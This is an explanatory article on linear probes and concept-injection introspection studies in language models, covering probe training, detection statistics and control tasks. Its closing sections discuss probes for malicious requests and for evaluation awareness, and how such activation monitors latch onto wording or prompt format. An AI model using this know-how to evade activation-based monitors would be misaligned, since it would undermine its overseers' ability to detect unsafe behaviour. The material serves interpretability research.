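# Linear probes and self-reports: two ways to detect concepts inside a language model, and why introspection studies keep them apart

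## What are linear probes and model self-reports?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the internal numbers of a neural network, to tell whether those numbers carry a given piece of information. A self-report is what a language model says, in its output, about its own internal state. Both can answer the same question, for instance whether the concept of bread is active inside the model at a given moment, but they reach the answer by different routes. The probe works directly on the numbers and owes its skill to examples that a person has labelled. The model has no channel except the words it produces. ("Linear probing" is also the name of a method for storing data in hash tables and of a way to grade pretrained networks; neither sense applies here.)

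### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) formally describes how the model turns the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and compares it with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The better a token's vector lines up with the text's vector, the more probable the token is. The program that runs the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation. This process produces all of a model's sentences, including those about itself.

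Between the text and the probabilities lie the layers, often several dozen of them. Almost all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each token position has a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call it the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

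Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms what is already at the position. Since each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Anything a layer or a researcher adds to the stream stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

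An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token position. In the studies most relevant here, this vector is usually taken from the residual stream.

### How a concept can be a direction

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across different contexts, such as a dog, the colour red or words of praise. Looking for a concept in a single neuron, which is one number in the list, mostly fails because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list.

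In a classic example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives a result close to "man" minus "woman". This suggests that there is a single direction for gender, and that moving a word's vector along it could change the word from male to female. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this idea to say that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims within the hypothesis: that a linear probe can read a concept (measurement), and that adding a vector can change it (intervention).

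Researchers measure a concept along a direction by multiplying each number in the activation by the corresponding number in the direction and adding up the products (a dot product). A large result means that the activation extends far along that direction.

The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A linear probe's accuracy also depends on how the researcher defines the concept. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99 percent, because those labels matched how the model encoded the board.

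The direction that adds a concept and the direction that best reads it can also differ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the concepts "cat" and "happy". If "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.6, 0.8) in a two-dimensional space, the directions overlap, so a probe that used the "cat" direction as its weights would register some "cat" in every happy sentence. A probe with the weights (1, −0.75) would not, because its dot product is 1 with "cat" and exactly 0 with "happy". It therefore helps to distinguish a concept vector, which is a direction that researchers associate with a concept (often the difference between average activations with and without it), from a probe's weights, which are whatever numbers best separate the labelled examples.

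### One concept, two readers

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes as a general tool for networks that classify images, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, each taking a reading without influencing the model or changing its weights. A probe outputs a score, which a threshold turns into a yes or no.

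To compare a probe with a self-report, a researcher needs to know what was inside the model, but can't be certain of that from ordinary text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) addresses this with concept injection, which adds a concept vector to a model's activations while it runs, so that the experimenter knows what is there. The technique is older and is usually called activation steering, but Lindsey added the step of asking the model about the injected concept.

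Suppose the concept is "bread", one of the examples in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Using Lindsey's method, the experimenter prompts the model with "Tell me about bread" and records the activation just before the reply begins. She does the same for many other words and subtracts their average activation from the bread activation to get the concept vector for bread. She then opens a new conversation unrelated to food, tells the model that researchers may inject thoughts into it, and asks whether it detects one. While the model computes its answer, she adds the bread vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer.

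In Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the raw length of concept vectors grows about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, according to *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), so adding a fixed multiple of the vector would add very different lengths at different layers. One solution is to set the strength relative to the existing activation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replaces the activation h with h + α‖h‖v, where v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of h and α is the strength. At α = 0.2, the injected vector is a fifth as long as the original activation. Equal values of α may still affect the model's behavior by different amounts.

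To illustrate the probe with invented numbers, suppose the activation has length 100 and α is 0.2, so the injection adds 20 units along the bread direction. Suppose also that in runs without an injection, the reading along that direction varies from prompt to prompt around zero, with a standard deviation of 6. A probe that answers "bread" whenever the reading exceeds 10 will then be right on about 95% of injected runs and wrongly answer "bread" on about 5% of runs without an injection.

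The task is harder for the model because it has not been given labelled examples of its own activations or a threshold. The bread vector is in its residual stream, where later layers can in principle use it, but the model has to express the result in words. A grader, often a second language model, then classifies the answer. The model may report an injected thought about bread, report no injected thought, or give a confused answer. Lindsey describes a run with the concept "ocean" in which the model denied any injected thought and then immediately remarked on how calm the ocean was. The concept had clearly reached the output, but the answer to the question was wrong.

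### Detection, identification and privileged access

Detection means distinguishing runs with an injected concept from runs without one. Either a linear probe or the model itself can do this, so a claim of detection is incomplete if it leaves out which one did. Identification means naming the injected concept.

Studies score detection and identification separately because a model can succeed at one and fail at the other. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models often detected an injection correctly and then guessed the wrong concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, the model fills in one field with yes or no and another with a single word for the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* defines a "forced identification rate", for which the experimenters write the opening of the model's answer so that it already claims a detection, and the model supplies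 only the name of the concept. This measures whether the model can name the concept, regardless of how readily it reports a detection.

The same paper argues that detecting an injected concept is more telling than naming it. A bread vector added late in the network can make the model say "bread" because it pushes towards that word. But to answer whether a thought has been injected, the model has to register that its internal state does not fit the conversation. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) illustrates the difference with an earlier case, in which the company boosted the representation of the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model without asking it about injected thoughts. The model talked about the bridge incessantly but gave no sign of noticing this until its own repeated mentions were in the text.

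For a probe, the relation between detection and identification depends on its training. A probe trained only on bread does both in one step, since a positive result already means bread. A researcher can also train a probe to detect whether any intervention is present without identifying the concept, as Ferrara (2026) did in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*.

A model's self-report can be true without depending on the internal state it describes. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because it learned to say so in training, without examining its internal state. Lindsey requires grounding as well as accuracy, meaning that if the internal state were different, the description would change accordingly. Experimenters can test this with injection, by changing the state and checking how the model's answer changes.

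A model has privileged access to its states if it has access to them that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. Ferrara tests for this by giving a copy of the model only the visible text. A self-report is evidence of privileged access when it contains more information than the copy could have inferred from that text. Unlike such an observer, a probe reads the model's activations, so a model could detect its own states less accurately than a probe and still have privileged access in this sense.

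Whether models have privileged access is an open question. Barez and colleagues consider the reports of injected concepts the most direct evidence for it. They also cite contrary evidence from Song and colleagues, who found that models predict their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is) no better than they predict that of other models. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

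### Counting hits and false alarms

A linear probe and a self-report can be scored with the same statistics because each gives a yes or a no on every run. A hit is a yes on a run with an injection, and a false positive is a yes on a run without one. The hit rate means little without the false positive rate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the version of Gemma-3-27B that had not yet been trained to be an assistant claimed to detect an injected thought on around 40 percent of runs with an injection, but it also did so on 42.3 percent of runs without one, so its hit rate is not evidence that it could detect injections.

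Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of clean runs that correctly get a no. Guessing gives 50 percent. The table shows balanced accuracy for the earlier bread probe and two invented models, with 100 injected and 100 clean runs each.

| Detector | Hits | False positives | Balanced accuracy | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread probe | 95 | 5 | 95% | 3.29 | 0 |
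| Cautious model | 20 | 1 | 59.5% | 1.48 | +1.58 |
| Eager model | 99 | 80 | 59.5% | 1.48 | −1.58 |

The last two columns come from signal-detection theory, which treats a detector as something that collects evidence and gives a positive result when the evidence passes a threshold. Evidence varies from run to run, so the theory uses two bell curves, one for clean runs and one for injected runs. The distance between their centres in standard deviations is called d′ ("d-prime"). It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate), where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For the probe, d′ is 1.645 − (−1.645), or 3.29. The criterion is minus half the sum of the same two z values, and it measures where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between the two centres. A positive criterion means the threshold is above the midpoint, so the detector needs more evidence to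 give a positive result.

The cautious and the eager model separate injected from clean runs equally well and differ only in how readily they say yes. Real models differ in this way too. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied when models call a software tool. They found two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool while the other called it on most examples. The distinction matters for self-reports because a model that nearly always denies having injected thoughts may be insensitive to them or merely reluctant to report them. As Ferrara points out, a model that always says yes scores a d′ of 0, even though it reports every injection.

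AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a random injected run a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It suits probes because they produce graded scores. Yes-or-no answers produce mostly ties, and AUROC then equals balanced accuracy. The cautious model would score 0.595 on its yes-or-no answers. If the experimenter could measure the evidence behind those answers, and it followed the two bell curves, the same model would score about 0.85. An AUROC from a probe's graded scores is therefore not directly comparable to one from a model's yes-or-no answers.

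d′ has no finite value when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because the z value of that rate is infinite. This happens often in introspection studies, where many models never claim a detection on clean runs. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the usual remedy, a log-linear correction that adds 0.5 to each count of yes answers and 1 to each number of runs. The corrected d′ depends partly on the number of runs, even when the observed rates are the same. Zero false positives in 100 clean runs contribute 2.58 to d′, while zero in 30 contribute only 2.14.

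## How does a linear probe read a concept from activations?

A researcher first makes several choices that affect the result, such as which texts to use and which of the model's activations to record. The researcher then fits a linear probe's weights and threshold to labelled activations and tests the probe on activations not used for fitting.

### Collecting and recording examples

To build a probe for bread, a researcher needs texts with the concept and texts without it. If all her bread texts came from recipes and all her control texts from news reports, the probe might learn to separate recipes from news. Pairs of texts that differ only in the concept reduce this risk. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting one group's average activation from the other's cancels out whatever the paired texts share.

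With concept injection, the experiment supplies the labels. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe this way on OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers. They gave the model passages of nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one sentence, and used that sentence's number as the label.

A 64-layer model that processes a 100-token prompt computes 6,400 residual-stream activations. Rubin and colleagues gave their probe one of these, a vector of 5,120 numbers from layer 24 at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studied true and false statements, instead used activations at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. Activations at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" were close together whether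 they were true or false.

A researcher can also combine activations from several token positions. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares using the last token with using the average over all tokens, the maximum of each activation value across tokens, and a weighted average. Researchers have not agreed on the best choice. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), averaging gave the best truthfulness probes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the last token worked better than the maximum, but did not report a comparison with averaging.

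Researchers often choose a layer by training a probe at each one and keeping the most accurate. If they choose the layer and measure accuracy on the same data, the reported accuracy can be too high. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) acknowledges a milder form of this problem and treats its accuracies as evidence that the labels are recoverable, not as unbiased estimates. Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem by fixing the layer in advance, at about 44 percent of the model's depth. When they later tried ten depths, the average AUROC at their chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best in each of their three models.

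Since the model's weights don't change, the researcher can run the model once and store the activations. Reading stored activations from disk let Alain and Bengio process about 6,000 images per second, compared with about 100 when running their network.

The researcher then sets aside some of the examples, often 20 percent, for testing. Rubin and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. They kept all trials from the same passage in the same part, so the probe could not score well by recognising passages from its training data. With a very strong injection, using a vector four times as long as a typical activation, their probe identified the right sentence in 99.1 percent of held-out trials, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing.

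### Three ways to choose the weights

The most common method is logistic regression, which turns an activation h into a probability p that the concept is present:

p = σ(w·h − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, w is the list of weights, w·h is their dot product with the activation h, and b is the threshold. The function σ, called the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at zero, so whenever w·h exceeds b, the probe's output is above 0.5, which makes "present" the more likely answer.

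Fitting means finding the w and b that make the known labels as probable as possible. For each example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss much more. A computer adjusts w and b step by step to lower the average loss. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. For more than two labels, such as the nine sentence numbers, the probe has a separate list of weights for each label.

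The difference-of-means method needs no search. As with a concept vector, the researcher subtracts the average activation without the concept (μ₀) from the average with it (μ₁):

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the concept mean is (3, 1), and the control mean is (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0). The midpoint between the means is (2, 1), and placing the threshold there gives b = 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4. A new activation of (2.6, 0.5) has a dot product of 5.2 with w, so its score is 5.2 − 4 = 1.2. The sigmoid of 1.2 is about 0.77, so the probe classifies the concept as present.

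That 0.77 is a correct probability if both labels are equally common and the activations in each class follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 in every direction. If the variance were 0.25 instead, the same activation would be much stronger evidence, and the correct probability would be about 0.99. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) deals with part of this problem by keeping the difference-of-means direction and fitting b with logistic regression.

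The difference of means also ignores how the numbers vary together. Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, corrects for this:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies within a class and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept.

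In the example, suppose x and y each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The weights become (3.125, −1.875) and the midpoint threshold becomes 4.375. Although y averages 1 with or without the concept, it now gets a negative weight because it is correlated with the noise in x. In the activation (2.6, 0.5), y is below its average, which would normally go with a low x. An x of 2.6 is therefore stronger evidence for the concept than it would be on its own, and the probability rises from 0.77 to 0.94. Over many activations drawn from bell curves like these, the AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.96.

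The difference of means gives the same direction as linear discriminant analysis when activations vary equally in all directions. *The Geometry of Truth* includes a proof that logistic regression also finds the same direction as linear discriminant analysis, given unlimited data and two classes with the same covariance. On real, limited data, the three methods give different weights.

The covariance correction works less well when the probe's training data differ from the data it is applied to. *The Geometry of Truth* therefore uses the correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and uses the plain difference of means elsewhere. The plain difference of means transferred to new datasets about as well as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, but less well in the 7-billion-parameter version.

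### Why probes need regularisation

Rubin and colleagues trained each probe on 288 trials, with 5,120 weights for each label. With so many more weights than examples, a probe can fit almost any labelling of the training data, even a random one, so a perfect training score is meaningless. Researchers therefore test probes on held-out data, and some also run control tasks with random labels.

Logistic regression has an additional problem here. Once the weights separate the training examples perfectly, doubling w and b always lowers the loss further, so there is no best finite solution. Regularisation solves this by adding a cost for large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

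average loss + α‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. A large weight now has to reduce the loss enough to justify its cost, which discourages the probe from relying on quirks of a few examples. If α is too large, the probe also ignores useful information, so researchers usually try several values on a separate set of examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* fixes the penalty at 10 and first rescales every number in the activations to mean 0 and variance 1. Without rescaling, the penalty would fall hardest on numbers with a small spread, because they need large weights to have any effect.

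For linear discriminant analysis, the shortage of examples means that Σ has no inverse. There are directions in which the training activations don't vary at all, and the formula would divide by that zero variance. Sadeghi and Becker use the standard remedy, which adds a constant λ to the variance of every number:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small λ keeps most of the covariance correction, while a very large λ brings the probe's direction back towards the difference of means. In the two-number example, the ratio of the weight on y to the weight on x is −0.6 with no regularisation, −0.3 with λ = 1, and approaches zero as λ grows.

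Sadeghi and Becker tested this family of probes on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations of model and concept, the probe worked best when λ was close to the average variance of the numbers in the activation. Its AUROC was then 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. The gap is much larger than in *The Geometry of Truth*, probably because the data differed. *The Geometry of Truth* trained its probes on simple statements that varied little except in their truth. Sadeghi and Becker used questions with many candidate answers and Yelp reviews, which vary in many more ways besides the label.

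An accurate probe may still be a poor guide to the concept's direction in activation space. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split its data into halves and compared the directions computed from each half. In one model's English data, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.79 for the difference of means and only 0.33 for logistic regression weights. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because it used the layer where that method's directions agreed most. Still, logistic regression can produce quite different weights from a different sample of training texts, which matters if a researcher wants to use them as a concept vector.

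### The first probes across layers

Researchers had been training classifiers on the activations of language networks since about 2015, mostly to look for grammatical information. Alain and Bengio used the technique to compare the layers of image classifiers. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the same label the network was learning to predict.

The first experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Before training, a probe on the network's layers, whose weights were still random, could already reduce the error from 8 percent to 2 percent. After training, the error fell at nearly every layer.

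They then moved to two larger networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99 percent of the time. The error was 94 percent after the first of the network's 16 blocks and 31 percent after the last, and it rose only once in between, by one percentage point. Some layers of Inception v3 had hundreds of thousands of numbers or more, so they gave each probe 1,000 of them chosen at random. They found the same steady improvement with depth.

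Alain and Bengio explain this result by saying that the layers change the form of the information about the photograph. The layers can't add information, because everything in them comes from the pixels. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same image file as code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person who needs to notice the lion in time can only use the photograph. A linear probe's score likewise measures how easily a linear classifier can extract a concept, so a low score doesn't mean that the information is absent.

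The improvement with depth also comes partly from the choice of label. The last layer of these networks is itself a linear classifier for the 1,000 categories, so training pushes the final activations towards a form that a linear probe for those categories can use. A language model's training doesn't do this for an arbitrary concept, and the best layer to probe may be well before the last.

### Why linear readouts work in transformers

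It isn't obvious that a weighted sum should recover concepts from a network whose computations are mostly nonlinear. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture of transformers explains it. They make four assumptions:

- Each layer adds its output to the residual stream.
- Attention moves information between token positions through a linear map, and the output layer is also linear.
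- The model applies the same weights at every position.
- The score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation.

Suppose the model has to extract a concept, such as France, through one of these linear maps. The map is a fixed list of weights, w, and it extracts the value w·h from the activation vector h. This value should be the same for "the country of the Eiffel Tower" and "the country whose capital is Paris", so their activations must match along w, though they can differ in any direction perpendicular to it. The information about France therefore has to lie along the same direction in every context, where a linear probe can find it.

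The argument is valid, but its premise already contains much of the conclusion. Saurez and colleagues define the relevant concepts as those that a linear map can extract, so the theorem doesn't show which concepts these are. They acknowledge that it also leaves out information the model uses nonlinearly, such as when attention determines which positions to draw from. They present their account as complementing earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, which attributes linear representations to next-token prediction and the way gradient descent finds solutions.

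In their experiment, they trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic, with a nonlinear output layer in place of the usual linear one. The network reached about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 percent. In some training runs the network arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, as ordinary transformers often do on such tasks, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. So a network with a nonlinear readout can still represent information in a linear format, but it doesn't have to.

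Saurez and colleagues also predict that the activations for a concept's name should point in the concept's direction. In LLaMA3-8B, they used the activations for the names of five countries as weights, with no further training. These weights matched descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" to the right country 83 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. That figure comes from the best of the model's many attention heads, so it somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Still, the result supports building concept vectors from prompts that simply name the concept.

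### Reading activations without concept labels

A probe can only find a concept that a researcher has chosen and labelled. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels or training. It applies the model's own output layer to an activation from an earlier layer:

token scores = W·h(ℓ)

The logit lens multiplies the activation at layer ℓ by the output matrix W, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The result shows which tokens would score highest if the model stopped computing at that layer. The score for "bread" is the dot product of the activation with the row for "bread", so the logit lens works like a large set of linear probes whose weights come from the model's own training.

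Those weights are used to predict the next token, so a high score for "bread" means that the activation favours "bread" as the next token, which is different from containing information about bread. Barez and colleagues add that earlier layers may encode information in a format that the output layer can't use. A variant called the tuned lens corrects for this by learning a linear adjustment for each layer, trained to match the model's final predictions. Both versions score single tokens, so a concept like photoperiodism, which the model may split into several tokens, is hard to recognise.

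Sparse autoencoders also do without concept labels, but they need a lot of training. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few reusable features. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, most of which are zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h from z. In the basic version, training minimises

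‖h − decoder(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature strengths, so a larger λ pushes the network to use fewer features at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space.

This training doesn't link features to concepts, so the researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature represents, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature may respond to bread, another to all baked goods, and several others may represent almost the same concept as one another. But she can also discover concepts she wouldn't have thought to look for.

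If a researcher already knows the concept and has labelled examples, a probe usually detects it better than autoencoder features do, according to the comparisons that Barez and colleagues review. The researcher can also combine the two methods. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* selects the autoencoder features that differ most between labelled examples with and without a concept, then trains a linear probe on only those features.

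## What does high probe accuracy establish?

High probe accuracy establishes that a label can be linearly recovered from particular activations on a particular distribution of inputs. For example, if a bread probe scores an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out activations, then a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and token position separates texts labelled "bread" from other texts, as long as the texts resemble those in the test set. Barez and colleagues consider this enough for comparing layers, auditing whether a model encodes sensitive information, and generating hypotheses. High accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information, which takes an intervention to test.

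Researchers often want to draw the stronger conclusion that the activations represent the concept itself, such as bread or deception. But there are several other possible explanations for the same score, and researchers can rule out most of these with controls.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A probe with enough weights and examples can learn a task on its own, using the activations only to identify the word it has been given. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in English sentences, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. They then built a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these tags,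 so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results in percent for linear probes and for small neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
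| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags, and its much greater capacity for memorising could easily explain the difference. The linear probe also memorises a lot. Limiting it to rank 10, so that its 45 lists of weights are all combinations of the same ten lists, reduces memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy.

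Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe can rely more on word identity there.

A control task is only useful if it tests for a shortcut that the probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves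 each position's success rate. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

A simpler check is to shuffle all the training labels and fit the probe again. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this while leaving the activations and the test labels unchanged. Unlike in a control task, the same word can have different labels, so memorising the labels doesn't help on new examples, and the probe should score at chance. A score well above chance suggests a flaw in the procedure, such as choosing the best of many layers on the test data.

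Repeating the shuffle many times gives a significance test. *Excess Separability* (2026) computes

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 4 of 1,000 shuffles match the real score, p is 5/1,001, or about 0.005. The method picks the best-scoring layer again for each shuffle, so the comparison accounts for that selection.

### Do activations contain anything that the text lacks?

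Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. They argue that a probe estimates mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

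I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the activation, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. An imperfect probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary. Its expected loss, H_q(T | R), is therefore at least as large as H(T | R), which gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tag, H(T), was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT, an early transformer, left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so by this estimate BERT's activations held at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A better probe raises this lower bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex.

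Pimentel and colleagues object to probing because a model computes its activations R from the sentence S by a fixed rule. This computation can't add information about the grammatical label T, so I(T; R) can't exceed I(T; S). If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which they consider a mild assumption, the sentence can in principle be recovered from the activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, whatever the model has learned. This would be true even of an untrained network, as long as it keeps sentences distinct.

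The usual reply is that probes measure how easy the information is to extract, which Alain and Bengio illustrate with a photograph of a lion. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this is a sensible aim, and that a simple probe may show whether information is in a form that later processing can readily use. But they object that nobody had rigorously defined ease of extraction. They add that counting a probe's layers isn't a good substitute for a definition, since a network with one hidden layer can approximate almost any function if it is wide enough.

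*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message has to describe the probe and supply whatever the probe leaves uncertain about the labels. If a simple probe predicts the labels well, the message is short. If the labels are random, as in a control task, the probe has to memorise them, so the message is long even if the probe ends up accurate.

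Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks for penalising memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They prefer to compare activations with a simpler representation of the same words, mainly fastText, which gives each word a vector that doesn't depend on the sentence. On parts of speech, BERT provided more information than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and never by more than 9 percent of the total uncertainty. On grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, the largest gain was 12 percent. Much of a part-of-speech probe's success therefore comes from identifying the word.

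The disagreement is largely about what a probe is for. The most powerful probe best estimates the total information in a representation. But a researcher who wants to know whether a later layer could detect "bread" with a weighted sum has good reason to use a linear probe, and selectivity helps her judge how much of the probe's score comes from memorisation.

The theorem also doesn't apply to concept injection. An injected bread vector doesn't come from the text, so the activations contain information that the input lacks. A probe that separates injected runs from clean runs of the same prompt can't be doing so using information from the prompt.

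### When a probe picks up the wording

A probe trained on ordinary text can rely on any feature of the wording that correlates with the label. If toxic comments contain more swear words, a probe for swear words will look like a probe for toxicity. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal this, because it also breaks the link between swear words and the label. To check for this, researchers instead train a classifier on the same text and labels, without the model's activations.

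*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used a classifier that counts words and pairs of words, giving more weight to rare ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.903 on toxicity. Probes that were transferred to two language models without new labels reached 0.952 and 0.926, so activations added only a little. Word counts did worse on sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" is positive.

A harder comparison uses requests whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 such requests to test probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were correct about 79 percent of the time on the property each request was designed to disguise. Two text classifiers, one using word sequences and the other a separate model's sentence embeddings, were correct about 62 percent of the time. This is evidence that the probes used more than surface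 cues, although a stronger text classifier might close some of the gap.

Researchers can also remove the cues. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes that detected malicious requests with a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Removing highly predictive words lowered this to below 0.10, which is far worse than guessing and means the probes ranked most malicious requests below harmless ones. The remaining text evidently still differed between the two groups, but in a way that pushed the probes' scores in the wrong direction. In a small pilot, training on malicious and harmless requests with the same vocabulary made probes substantially more robust.

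A probe can also rely on cues other than words, such as the format of a prompt. Some researchers have used probes to argue that models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use, which they call evaluation awareness. But test questions usually come in a standard benchmark format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* partly separated format from whether a prompt was a test by varying the format and rewriting prompts. It found that the probes responded overwhelmingly to the format and failed on free-form prompts.

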